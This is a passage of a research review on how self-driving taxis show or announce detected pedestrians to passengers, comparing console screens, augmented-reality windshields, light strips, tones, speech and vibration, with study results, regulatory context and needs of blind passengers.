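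The argument for showing less is that passengers have no duty to supervise the car, so a screen that keeps drawing their attention gives them unnecessary work. Waymo found strong colours too insistent and chose muted ones. Powell also said that people tend to trust the cars fairly quickly. If so, a picture that reassures new passengers may be clutter once they are used to the car. Electrek argues that Waymo, with more than 3,000 vehicles and about 500,000 paid rides a week, now competes on how the ride feels, which also gives it a commercial reason to show less.

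These positions share an aim, which Waymo described with the phrase "lean back" in both Powell's interview and the 2026 announcement. In the interview, Waymo gave this aim as a reason to keep sounds rare, while the screen still drew every pedestrian's arms and legs. By 2026, Waymo was giving it as a reason to let the screen go dim.

I think the better design is a quiet screen that shows an explanation when the car does something unexpected, because passengers can't know in advance when they will want one. Someone who turns on Calm Mode at the start of a ride may still want to know about a child who makes the car brake ten minutes later. Powell described a similar design, in which the car plays a sound, always with a message on the screen, if it brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see. This would suit Calm Mode well, but Waymo's announcement doesn't say whether a sudden stop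 restores the display. Experiments can test part of this argument by measuring whether drawing pedestrians on the screen makes passengers more aware or only more comfortable.

### What the rules require

No US federal vehicle-safety standard requires a robotaxi to tell its passengers which people or objects it has detected. NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance suggests that a self-driving system should be able to inform its operator or occupants whether it is engaged, working properly or malfunctioning. A car could follow this guidance without showing passengers the pedestrians it detects.

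California doesn't appear to require it either. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry passengers in driverless cars, requires them to file a Passenger Safety Plan and update it when a change in their operations materially affects it. The plan in Waymo's January 2026 filing covers how the company teaches passengers about the service, how they get help and how they leave the car safely. Its description of the screens doesn't mention a view of surrounding road users, which Waymo would probably have included there if the commission required one.

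The plan describes one warning based on what the car detects. If a passenger opens the door while a cyclist, scooter or other road user is approaching, the car alerts the passenger with a sound and a message. Waymo presents this as a feature of its cars and cites no rule requiring it.

On this evidence, Waymo could stop showing pedestrians on its screens in California without breaking a rule about passenger information. The filing doesn't show what regulators require in China or Europe, which have separate rules for driverless cars.

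## What visual pedestrian displays do to awareness and perceived safety

Researchers test displays that show pedestrians by putting people in simulated self-driving cars, or showing them videos of rides, with and without a display. Participants often feel safer and better informed with one, especially when it makes no mistakes. There is less evidence that they know more about what is happening on the street, and the best of it comes from a kind of display that robotaxis don't have.

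Much of this work comes from Mark Colley and Enrico Rukzio's group at Ulm University in Germany. The group's studies share questionnaires and often the same simulated city, so a weakness in the method can affect several results.

### Where to show the pedestrian

A screen in the console shows the pedestrian on a picture of the street. A head-up display projects symbols or text onto a small part of the windshield. An augmented-reality windshield display can put graphics anywhere on the glass, so a circle can stay on a child as he moves. A light strip below the windows glows in the pedestrian's direction.

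Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, sort displays by how closely they link information to its location in the street. An augmented-reality circle appears on the pedestrian. A light strip only points towards her, so two people in the same direction share one light. A warning on a head-up display need not be linked to her position. Of the 72 entries in their classification of earlier designs, 59 were for cars with a human driver and 13 were for automated driving.

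Augmented-reality windshields exist mostly in simulators, partly because of geometry. A graphic on the glass lines up with a pedestrian from only one position. If a passenger moves her head sideways by a distance h, the graphic misses the pedestrian by

miss = h × (D / d − 1)

where d is the distance from her eyes to the graphic and D is the distance to the pedestrian. With the glass 1 metre away and the pedestrian 20 metres away, leaning over by 10 centimetres moves the circle 1.9 metres off target, which is enough to mark the wrong person. Optics that make the graphic appear 10 metres ahead would cut the error to 10 centimetres, but such an image is visible only from a small range of head positions. Two passengers sitting side by side would need two different pictures. A simulator with one viewer avoids the problem because the computer draws the street and the graphics together.

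### Matching the drawing to the street

To use a figure on a console screen, a passenger has to look down to find it, work out the direction and distance it stands for, then look up and pick out the right person. If several people are walking about, she may have to start over. A circle displayed above the pedestrian's head removes the need to search.

*Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load*, by Colley, Bräuner and colleagues, compared the two formats in virtual reality in 2020. Fifteen people, twelve of them students, took five rides of five minutes each. One ride had no display. On the others, coloured symbols appeared either on a tablet in the console or above the pedestrians' heads. The simpler symbols showed only whether the car had recognised a pedestrian's intention, while the more detailed ones also showed the car's prediction of whether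 they would cross or stay on the pavement.

The tablet took more effort, with participants rating the workload of the simpler tablet version 5.51 on a 20-point scale, compared with 2.99 for the detailed augmented-reality version. One participant complained that with the tablet "the pedestrian in the real world must always be searched for", and that there was sometimes too little time. This is plausible because the simulated car detected people up to 35 metres away, a distance a car covers in 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h. Trust was 3.86 without a display and 5.33 with the detailed augmented-reality version.

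Colley and colleagues could not be sure whether participants disliked the matching or just the drawing. A later experiment supports the matching explanation. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, showed 32 people five versions of the same 50-second simulated ride online. One version had no display. The other four coloured in the road users, either on a tablet or directly over the scene on the windshield, with or without road signs. If matching makes a tablet hard to use, adding signs should hurt the tablet more than the windshield. When the signs were added, the tablet's usability score fell slightly, from 64.1 to 62.7 out of 100, while the windshield's rose from 73.8 to 77.7.

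Self-rated awareness, measured with SART, was 16.25 with no display, 16.94 with a tablet showing all objects and 19.56 with an augmented-reality windshield display showing the same objects. Compared with no display, the tablet's benefit was negligible, while the windshield display's 3.3-point benefit was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. Trust rose from 4.29 with no display to 5.17 with the full windshield display, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

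The windshield's higher SART score compared with the tablet came almost entirely from participants' ratings of their own understanding, which were 1.85 points higher with augmented reality, averaged over the versions with and without signs. Participants also rated both the demand on their attention and the attention they supplied lower, by 1.05 and 1.01 points, but these differences nearly cancel out in the score. They felt better informed without reporting that they paid more attention. One participant recalled being "alert at every encounter" without a display, and feeling safer and more in control with one. The display may have given that person a reason to watch the road less.

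The tablet, which did little for awareness in this experiment, is the format closest to the separate screens that Waymo, Tesla and Baidu use. The comparison may be unfair to the tablet because it took up only a small part of the picture on participants' monitors. A large screen in front of a back-seat passenger could be easier to read. A separate drawing can also reassure people, even though they have to match it to the real scene. Colley and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Renate Häuslschmid and colleagues in which a miniature model of the car's surroundings raised trust more than a simulated chauffeur did.

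### A child, a blind person and a dog

The critical-situations study left out console screens, which had done worse in earlier work, and compared the other formats. Colley and colleagues gave 20 people five virtual-reality rides of about three minutes each. On every ride, a child ran after a ball, a blind person crossed the road and a dog got in the way.

The head-up display showed a warning triangle and a message such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street". The augmented-reality version circled the child in turquoise and showed a similar message that moved with him. The light strip lit up in his direction and flashed when the car braked. A fourth design coloured road users throughout the ride according to how much priority the car gave them, and added the message in an emergency.

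| Display | Perceived safety (1–7) | Helped passengers understand the car's intention (1–7) | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 2.10 | 4.80 |
| Head-up display | 6.21 | 6.20 | 1.80 |
| Augmented reality | 6.19 | 6.15 | 2.10 |
| Light strip | 5.79 | 5.35 | 2.95 |
| Priority colours | 5.76 | 6.10 | 3.35 |

Passengers felt safer with any of the displays than with none, but the differences in perceived safety between displays were too small to be reliable. The displays differed most clearly in understanding, where the light strip did worse than the other three. It showed where something was but not what it was. It still raised perceived safety by almost 1.5 points, so passengers evidently don't need a message, or even a picture, to feel reassured. Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Andreas Löcken and colleagues, in which 18 people trusted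 a car more when a simulated light strip showed both the hazard and the car's planned path.

The head-up display may have matched the augmented-reality version because both showed the same reason in words. If the words mattered most, a carmaker doesn't need an augmented-reality windshield to explain a stop. But these emergencies involved few pedestrians whom a passenger could confuse. On a crowded pavement, a passenger who read "child on street" would have to search for the child, so a circle around the child would be more useful.

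The ride without a display was at a disadvantage because the researchers told participants in advance that it would show nothing in critical situations, and asked them to judge the different ways of showing such situations. Participants then gave the car lower ratings even for things the display could not have affected. With augmented reality, they rated its braking and acceleration 5.00 out of 6, compared with 4.05 without a display, although it drove identically, and they also thought better of its developers. Colley and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. The same effect probably raised the perceived-safety scores for the displays somewhat.

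The displays made participants more accurate about one thing, how far away the car recognised critical situations. They estimated 4.5 metres without a display and about 9.4 metres with the head-up or augmented-reality display, while the correct answer was 17 metres. This is a small piece of evidence that displays improve calibration, though it comes from a simulated car that never failed to detect anyone.

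### Asking passengers what they saw

All these results depend on people's ratings of their own experience. In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) also tested what participants knew. At the Technical University of Munich, they put 32 people in a driving simulator with the street projected around them in 3D. Participants sat in the driver's seat, but the steering wheel and pedals did nothing, so in effect they were passengers.

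Each person took four rides of about three minutes through a simulated city, with the windshield display on or off and in clear weather or fog. The fog hid everything more than about 50 metres away. Other cars pulled out of parking spaces or ran red lights, and children and dogs crossed in front of the car.

The display outlined possible threats in yellow and immediate ones in red. Arrows on the road showed where other cars were approaching from, and a bar marked the car's estimated stopping point under hard braking. Panels at the edges showed traffic rules, right of way and the reason for driving slowly. When the display was off, only the speed, route and trip information remained.

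At set points the researchers paused the ride for a SAGAT-style test, with questions such as why the car had just slowed down.

| | Clear, display off | Clear, display on | Fog, display off | Fog, display on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points scored | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-rated awareness (1–19) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| Felt safe (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Felt stressed (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
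| Trusted the car (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

Each ride had a maximum score of 10 to 12 points, so passengers gave about two more correct answers with the display in clear weather and nearly three more in fog. They scored higher in fog with the display than in clear weather without it. This is good evidence that a display can make passengers more aware as well as more comfortable.

The size of the gain may not carry over to a robotaxi. The researchers had scripted the hazards, so the display could mark them reliably. Participants also knew they would be questioned and had nothing else to do. A rider looking at her phone would miss a red outline on the windshield unless something made her look up. Lindemann and colleagues designed the display for nervous newcomers who watch the road, and they accept that people busy with something else might find it annoying.

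Participants gained points for identifying real threats but lost none for naming harmless objects, so a display that made everything look dangerous would not have lowered their scores. Because the outlines appeared alongside arrows, road signs and explanations, the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of marking pedestrians. About half of the questions tested perception and the rest tested understanding or anticipation, but there were too few questions to compare the three.

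People's ratings of their own awareness matched their test scores poorly, which is a problem for other studies that rely on self-ratings. With the display off, people who rated their awareness higher tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With the display on, there was no significant correlation. In clear weather with the display on, people who felt best able to notice things tended to score slightly worse.

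Lindemann and colleagues used three rating questions of their own instead of SART, so the result does not directly discredit the Ulm scores. But it confirms the suspicion that a display can make people feel aware whether or not they are. On average both the ratings and the test scores rose, so a higher self-rating is some evidence that a group is more aware, but it is a poor guide to which passengers know what is happening around them.

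### Real streets and imperfect colours

In the Ulm simulation, the software coloured every object perfectly. For their second experiment, Colley and colleagues filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm from the passenger seat and ran the video through a segmentation model. The model made mistakes, and its colours flickered. The researchers left the flicker in to show how uncertain the recognition was.

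Forty-one people watched the video, just over three and a half minutes long, once with the colours and once without. Self-rated awareness rose from 16.61 without the colours to 21.02 with them, a larger gain than in the simulation. Trust barely changed, from 3.31 to 3.32, and mental effort did not differ significantly. One participant said the colours revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and admitted trusting the car more without them.

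Visible mistakes could explain why trust rose in the simulation but not on real video. The two experiments also differed in their participants, their scenes and the number of versions each person saw, so the comparison doesn't prove this. If the explanation is right, displays raise trust only when they show the car recognising everything.

The gain in self-rated awareness did not recur in a study with a different design. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) used a similar video of Ulm and the same kind of segmentation model, but showed each of 216 people in the United States only one version. SART scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The earlier gain of 4.4 points was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and an effect that large would probably have shown up in a sample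 of this size.

One likely reason is that people who watch the same street with and without colours can tell what the researchers are comparing, and will naturally say that the coloured version gave more information. Those who see only one version can't make that comparison. The participants also came from different countries, and in 2022 many of them saw the colours together with other graphics, which may have hidden a benefit. Still, a robotaxi passenger normally sees one display per ride, which is closer to the 2022 design.

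### Predictions and planned paths

The 2022 study by Colley and colleagues mainly examined what to show. It tested three kinds of graphics in every combination, including none, with eight groups of about 27 people. Detection graphics coloured in pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs. Prediction graphics put a dark blue circle over a pedestrian if the software predicted they would cross, a light blue one if it predicted they would stay put and a yellow one if the prediction was uncertain. They also showed the paths of other vehicles with arrows. The third kind showed the car's own planned path.

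Prediction graphics did worst, raising mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale and clutter ratings from 2.5 to 4.2 out of 7. People who saw predictions also rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower, at an average of 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7 among people who didn't. They rated its steering slightly lower too, although everyone watched the same drive. Perceived safety was highest in the groups that saw either no graphics or only detected objects.

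This result is disappointing in Endsley's terms, because predictions should help passengers anticipate what will happen, which a coloured outline does not do directly. Colley and colleagues suggest that a circle over a pedestrian's head prompted viewers to make their own prediction and compare it with the car's. That takes effort, and it makes viewers notice when the car's prediction looks wrong. Benchmark results show that intention prediction is often wrong.

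This would also explain why predictions seemed to help in 2020. In that virtual-reality study, the researchers had programmed the pedestrians' movements, so the software already had the information about who would cross. The 2022 predictions for pedestrians came from a real model applied to real people. Correct predictions may well be worth showing, but passengers in 2022 saw predictions only as good as existing software could make.

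Trust was lower with the planned path on the screen (3.11 out of 5) than without it (3.54). Colley and colleagues interpret the favourable ratings without graphics as a sign of overtrust, because participants trusted a car without knowing how it worked. But the study did not measure the car's reliability, and the car in the video presumably had a human driver. Participants had watched several minutes of competent driving, so their trust may have been reasonable. The graphics may also have lowered trust simply by being ugly or hard to follow.

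### Letting ratings choose the design

People differ in how much they want to see, so one average design may suit few of them. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used a program to tune the display to each person over three days. The 74 participants, all in the United States, watched simulated rides on their own computers.

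The program could adjust 16 settings of an augmented-reality windshield. Seven turned display features on or off, including coloured objects, pedestrians' intentions, the car's planned path and cars hidden behind buildings. The other nine controlled size or transparency. Even two choices per setting would give 65,536 combinations, far too many for anyone to try.

The program used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings from a small number of trials. On the first day the loop worked like this:

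1. The program picked a set of values for the 16 settings and showed a 33-second ride with that display.
2. The participant rated the ride for trust, perceived safety, predictability, mental effort, usefulness, satisfaction and looks.
3. The program used all of that person's ratings so far to estimate how untried settings would score, and how uncertain each estimate was.
4. It picked new settings that either looked promising or were uncertain enough to be worth trying, and returned to the first step.

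One group started with five random designs, then saw ten that the program chose. Two other groups went straight to ten optimised rides, one starting from an expert design and the other from a design the participant had made. At the end, everyone watched and rated a new three-minute ride.

A display that improves one rating can make another worse, so the program can keep several designs instead of choosing one. It treats a design as better than another only if the design is at least as good on every rating and better on at least one. Suppose design A scores 2.0 for safety and 4.0 for trust, B scores 1.5 and 4.5, and C scores 1.4 and 3.9. A and B are both better than C, but neither is better than the other, so the program keeps both as possible compromises.

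On the second and third days, the researchers let the program keep adapting the display for some participants, chosen at random, and froze the display for the rest. With the adapting display, perceived safety rose from 1.4 to 2.0 and then 2.2, on the scale from −3 to +3. Trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, and mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. With the frozen display, perceived safety hardly changed, and participants found the display less useful over time.

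Because participants were assigned at random, continued adaptation probably caused the difference, but people may have liked the new settings because they were better or simply because they were new. Most of the gain in perceived safety came between the first and second day, which Colley and colleagues describe as a novelty-like pattern, although trust kept rising on the third. A group whose display changed at random each day would have helped to separate the two explanations.

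The group that started from random settings rated trust and perceived safety higher than the group with the experts' design. That design averaged eight experts' choices, so it may have been a compromise that nobody would have picked. The result doesn't show that designers should leave the design to an optimiser, especially as the six starting groups had only about 12 people each.

One of those groups had no display on any of the three days. Colley and colleagues left it out of their pairwise comparisons because it had no design to adapt or freeze, and they refer instead to a 2025 study of the first day. An overall test that did include this group found differences in trust and perceived safety among the six groups, but such a test can't identify which groups differed. The three-day results therefore show that an adapting display pleased people more than a frozen one, but not whether either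 was better than no display.

A deeper problem with tuning a display to perceived safety is that if accurate information about a pedestrian worries a passenger and lowers her ratings, the program will tend to hide it. Over three days she could feel much safer while learning less about the street. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, so nobody knows whether this happened. An optimiser would be easier to defend if it also had to maximise the number of questions about the street that passengers answer correctly.

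### On the road

Participants in these experiments sat at a desk rather than in a moving car, so they didn't feel the car brake, and the child in the simulation couldn't be hurt. Lindemann and colleagues expect ratings for safety, comfort and trust to be higher in a laboratory than on the road. That difference alone wouldn't bias a comparison between displays, but real fear might change what people want from a display.

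Two groups published road tests in 2023. Lukas Flohr and colleagues built a prototype augmented-reality windshield that showed objects as software detected them. They tested it in a car using the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly does what participants are meant to think a machine is doing. Gwangbin Kim and colleagues used mixed reality in real vehicles to compare options for what a car should explain to passengers and when. They found that showing what the car perceived improved ratings of trust, safety and awareness without adding mental effort.

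Colley and colleagues cite both as support for showing detected objects and the planned path, and report that such displays improved usefulness and user experience in real vehicles. In the same passage, they write that the 2022 study found that showing the planned path increased trust, but the figures in that study show a decrease.

In the road tests, as in most of the simulator studies, passengers liked to see what the car had detected. The road tests, Lindemann's experiment and the studies by Häuslschmid and Löcken all come from outside the Ulm group, so the basic finding that displays can reassure people is unlikely to be a product of one laboratory's methods. The evidence on awareness is much more limited, because researchers can't freeze a real street to ask questions. They could stop the car safely soon after an event and ask what the passenger had noticed. This would rely on memory,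 but it would still be better than asking how aware she felt.

Such a test should also put the passenger in the back. Lindemann's participants sat in the driver's seat, and the Ulm researchers filmed their street videos from the front passenger seat. Colley and colleagues suggest that future studies check whether seating matters. It probably does with an augmented-reality windshield, since a headrest that hides the child from a back-seat rider would also hide the circle around him. She could still see a screen in front of her, so screens could be more useful than windshield displays in a robotaxi, even though they did worst in the laboratory.

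## Alerts by voice, sound and vibration, and what a passenger can do with them

In a car with a human driver, an alert about a child in the road is meant to make the driver brake in time. A passenger in a self-driving car can't do anything about the child, and by the time she hears an alert, the car is usually braking or about to brake. The alert can only inform or reassure her, and perhaps give her a moment to prepare for the braking. An alarm designed to interrupt whatever a driver is doing might also simply frighten a passenger.

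A few alerts are meant to prompt passengers to act, such as a reminder to buckle up or Waymo's warning that a cyclist is approaching an opening door. For an alert about the road ahead, designers have to choose which people trigger it, how early it comes, whether it describes what the car is doing or why, and whether the passenger hears, sees or feels it.

### What the car is doing, or why

The best-known experiment on the content of alerts tested drivers, so it applies only partly to passengers. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) used a driving simulator in which a voice spoke just before the car braked automatically. The message described what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. According to the summary in *Information vs situation*, people drove poorly when they heard only what the car was doing. They preferred hearing only why, and drove better with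 that message. They drove most safely when they heard both, but also had more negative feelings.

The main advantage of the combined message is that it improves driving, which doesn't apply to a passenger, but the negative feelings might remain. She also doesn't need a voice to tell her that the car is braking once the brakes are on.

Reasons can also help people predict what comes next. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving*, people learned from an AI driving coach. Those who heard only what to do also wanted to know why, and one said they "couldn't generalize" without a reason. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, concludes that giving reasons works better than describing actions. The review covers automated vehicles in general, so its conclusion isn't specific to passengers.

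Passengers do want to hear about actions they can't yet feel. In a Virginia Tech test-track study, *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle “Intentions”* (Basantis, 2019), people who had ridden without any alerts made 20 comments asking for more information. Twelve of those comments asked for turn signals, which the test car didn't use. "Turning left" is a "how" message, but it is useful because it comes before the turn.

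The German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied stops that are harder to explain, in which a driverless shuttle meets something it can't handle, stops safely and waits for help from a remote operator. In *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024) showed 49 people online a picture of a shuttle that had stopped because a car was blocking the road. Participants rated five versions of the shuttle's screen, each adding something to the one before.

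| Information added to the screen | Understanding and predictability (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.78 |
| "Obstacle detected", with a symbol | 3.39 |
| A request has gone to technical assistance | 3.56 |
| Expected delay | 3.86 |
| Next steps in resolving the stop | 4.13 |

The words "Obstacle detected" and their symbol made the largest single difference, and the only statistically significant one between neighbouring versions. The most useful information also depended on the situation, as participants rated the expected delay as more important when they imagined being late for an appointment.

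These ratings show how well people felt they understood. Because everyone saw all five versions, participants could probably tell what the researchers were comparing. DLR's *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025) says that greater transparency strengthens passengers' trust, but the experiment did not measure trust. A virtual-reality follow-up, *Towards User Transparency of a Vehicle’s Driving Behavior* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025), compared text with coloured paths, in which yellow marked a problem and grey marked alternatives for the remote operator to assess. The conference abstract gives no figures.

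Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Happening* that a system explaining the car's actions raised passengers' average trust by a little over 8%, a modest gain.

### Before, during or after

In 2019, Na Du and colleagues used a driving simulator to test the timing of a self-driving car's explanations with 32 people. Each person tried four versions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, one afterwards, and one that let the person approve or reject the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but anxiety and mental effort did not differ.

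The systematic review also recommends giving the explanation before the action, and calls for research to establish the best timing. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) played sounds two seconds before each manoeuvre in videos of a simulated ride. One participant with a visual impairment wanted them earlier.

An invented example shows when an early alert is possible. A robotaxi is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, while a passenger reads in the back. The distance and time it needs to stop are

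d = v² / 2a and t = v / a

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration.

**Early alert.** The car detects a child 50 metres ahead, in plain view and walking towards the kerb, and its software predicts that he will cross. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. To stop 5 metres short of him, it can travel another 20 metres before braking, which takes two seconds. That is enough time for a voice to say "Slowing for a pedestrian" and for the passenger to look up. But the message depends on a prediction, and such predictions are often wrong, so the car may announce a stop and then not make it because the child waits at the kerb.

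**Late alert.** The child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. The car travels 3 metres in the 0.3 seconds the software takes to confirm the detection. The car then brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared, and stops after another 10 metres and two seconds. If the same message starts when the brakes do and lasts 1.5 seconds, the car has slowed to 9 km/h by the time the passenger has heard it all. The message comes too late to prepare her, and no designer would delay the brakes to change that, but she still learns from it that the car stopped for a person and not for a plastic bag.

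**Silence.** The car makes the same hard stop without a message. The passenger looks up, but the child has already run out of view, so she doesn't know why the car stopped. Silence is more worrying if the car has announced other pedestrians, because it suggests the software missed this one. A sighted participant told Colley and colleagues that without a prompt sound, "we may be worried that the car didn't see it or detect it."

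Early alerts are easiest to give for turns, traffic lights and people in plain view. The riders Deng and He interviewed mostly wanted explanations for abnormal events such as sudden stops, but the car can often give these only during or after braking. A short tone could sound as the car brakes, followed by a spoken explanation. A cue before braking might also reduce carsickness if it came early enough for the passenger to react.

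### Tones, speech, light and vibration

A passenger who is reading will miss a message on a screen but will probably hear a sound. Basantis compared on-screen messages and sounds in a moving car, which few researchers have done. Volunteers aged 25 to 38 rode in pairs in the back of a converted Cadillac on a closed track, with nobody in the driver's seat. A researcher posing as a participant sat in the front passenger seat, with a brake hidden in the footwell. The car followed GPS points and could not detect anything, so the researchers programmed the alerts to match staged events, including an inflatable pedestrian crossing the road.

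Each volunteer had one of four setups throughout: a screen on the headrest in front, a series of tones, both, or neither. The sound alerts used no speech, only different tones for starting, stopping, speeding up, slowing down and a hazard in the car's path.

Volunteers who heard only tones reported more comfort, trust and safety than those who had only screens. The screen group gave the lowest ratings, below even the group with no alerts. However, each group had only six to eight people, and a stricter analysis that accounted for each person rating several rides did not identify alert type as a factor.

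The comments suggest that the screens did badly because people could compare the drawing with the road and notice that it lagged or put the car in the wrong place. Eight comments from the screen group mentioned inaccuracy, compared with one from the tones group. The tones may have done better because they contained less information that could be wrong. Volunteers also rated the tones as the clearest guide to the car's planned path, although no tone indicated a path. They evidently liked the tones and rated them highly even for things the tones didn't do, a halo effect like the one in the Ulm experiments.

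Colley and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nadri and colleagues in which adding sound to a visual display increased awareness. The systematic review recommends combining senses only when each conveys something different, and otherwise prefers a visual display alone. That preference fits poorly with the test-track results, and a visual display alone wouldn't help a passenger who isn't looking at it.

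Speech takes longer than a tone, but passengers don't have to learn what it means. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025) compared speech with text by giving 36 people a simulated ride in virtual reality. Half heard messages such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", and half read them. Trust was 0.25 points higher with speech on a seven-point scale, but the plausible range for the difference ran from −0.42 to 0.88, so the study can't show which produces more trust. Participants had little to do except watch the ride, so text had an advantage it wouldn't have with a passenger who was reading or asleep.

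Ambient light is less intrusive than sound and easier to notice than text on a screen. In the Ulm experiments, a light strip made passengers feel safer but explained less than words did. In the 2026 study by Colley and colleagues, dashboard lights turned cyan for routine manoeuvres and magenta for unexpected events, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing. Sighted participants rated these lights 4.0 out of 5, and participants with visual impairments rated them 3.5. Every version of the ride included the lights, so the study doesn't show whether they improved awareness or trust.

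Vibration could alert one passenger without disturbing the others, but the evidence for it is weak. Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, summarise several attempts to use touch to inform blind and low-vision passengers. In one, memorising what the vibration patterns meant took considerable effort. In another, adding touch to a voice interface did not significantly improve performance on a navigation task. A tactile device that presented traffic and route information increased mental workload. Learning the patterns might be worthwhile for someone who rides every day, but robotaxi designers can't assume that an occasional passenger knows them.

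### Too many alerts

Suppose a robotaxi passes 200 pedestrians in 15 minutes and slows for ten of them, braking sharply for one of the ten. If it plays a tone for every pedestrian it detects, the passenger hears one every four and a half seconds on average. Nineteen out of 20 tones are for pedestrians who don't affect the ride, so she will probably stop listening to the tones, including the one before the sharp stop.

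In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. A passenger can respond only by paying attention, but the same principle probably applies. Accurate alerts can also lose their value, as with the 200 tones, each of which marked a real person. Repeating the same wording probably makes alerts less useful too.

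One remedy is to limit what triggers an alert. On the Virginia Tech track, the hazard tone sounded only for a pedestrian in the car's path, though the screen also showed pedestrians crossing elsewhere. In the invented example, limiting tones to pedestrians who make the car slow down would leave ten tones, and limiting them to those who make it brake sharply would leave one.

In their 2023 road study, Gwangbin Kim and colleagues compared visual explanations that stayed on throughout the ride with ones that appeared only in risky situations. They concluded that the estimated risk could be used to time explanations, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed with information. The case for limiting explanations to risky situations is presumably stronger with sound, because a passenger can look away from a picture but can't easily stop hearing a voice.

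Passengers could also ask for explanations. In the study of a robotaxi tour guide called *RideGuide*, participants expected the assistant to explain why the vehicle had slowed or stopped. To do this, the assistant would need live driving data, which Waymo's Gemini assistant doesn't have.

Some information needs no alert because passengers can be told it before the ride. Basantis told seven volunteers in advance that the steering wheel would make a noise, that the car wouldn't follow the lane lines exactly and that the track was closed to other traffic. They rode without alerts but reported more comfort, trust and safety than eight volunteers who had neither alerts nor the briefing. Knowing that the track was closed may account for much of the difference, but it is still easy to warn a first-time rider about a harmless noise.

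These studies don't show how quickly passengers tire of alerts. A sound that passengers welcome on a first ride could irritate them by the twentieth, but volunteers at Virginia Tech spent only about 40 minutes in the car, and the videos in the 2026 auditory study lasted about six minutes each.

### Passengers who cannot see the road

A blind passenger can feel the car stop, but an announcement may be the only way for her to learn that someone is crossing in front of it. Blind people who use services such as Uber told Brewer and Kameswaran that they liked drivers to describe landmarks on the way and obstacles at the destination. They would ask if a driver didn't, but a robotaxi has no driver to ask. In focus groups run by Julian Brinkley and colleagues, 45% of visually impaired participants said passengers needed a system to make them more aware of their surroundings.

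In a 2026 study, Colley and colleagues examined how much a car should announce. Thirty-five people, 12 of them with visual impairments, watched or listened to three videos of the same ride through a simulated city and countryside. Three of the 12 were blind, and most of the others had some sight.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Safety sounds | Also manoeuvres and route updates | Also sights and the area around the destination |
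| Trust (1–5) | 3.10 | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 16.5 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Understanding (part of SART) | 12.2 | 15.0 | 15.8 |

Trust rose between the low and medium versions, then levelled off. Awareness appeared to keep rising, but no two versions differed in a statistically reliable way after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Self-rated understanding was reliably higher in the high version than in the low one. Colley and colleagues warn that the amount of information itself affects SART scores. Perceived safety varied overall with the amount of information, but no two versions differed reliably.

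The paper is somewhat unclear about what the low version contained. It describes warning signals as part of the safety information, but its list of notifications puts the sound for a sudden stop for pedestrians under vehicle control, which belongs to the medium version. If people in the low version heard nothing when the car stopped for pedestrians, some of the gain in trust may have come from that one sound.

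Participants with visual impairments rated the usefulness of information about crossing pedestrians at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for information about sights. They also found the high version less practical than the medium one, while sighted participants rated the two about equally. One visually impaired participant asked for a way to switch off the "sightseeing stuff", while another wrote, "I'm blind, so I need a lot more info," such as the car's speed and how much of the journey was complete. The second also singled out the description of the destination, which gave the locations of parked vehicles, benches and clear places to get out.

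Unlike most passenger alerts, that description is something a blind passenger can act on, by choosing which door to use. A sighted passenger may find the same sentence unnecessary. One amount of speech is therefore unlikely to suit everyone, which is a reason to let passengers choose, as Waymo does with its three levels of announcements.

Videos are a poor substitute for a ride, especially for blind people, who can learn a lot from how a real car moves. Ma and colleagues therefore took 16 blind and low-vision people on the road for focus groups, in a van whose human driver stayed silent to imitate a self-driving car. Seven were totally blind, and the average age was 56. After the ride, the participants handled objects that represented ways of communicating by touch, including a small vibrating motor, a heat pad and a pair of magnets.

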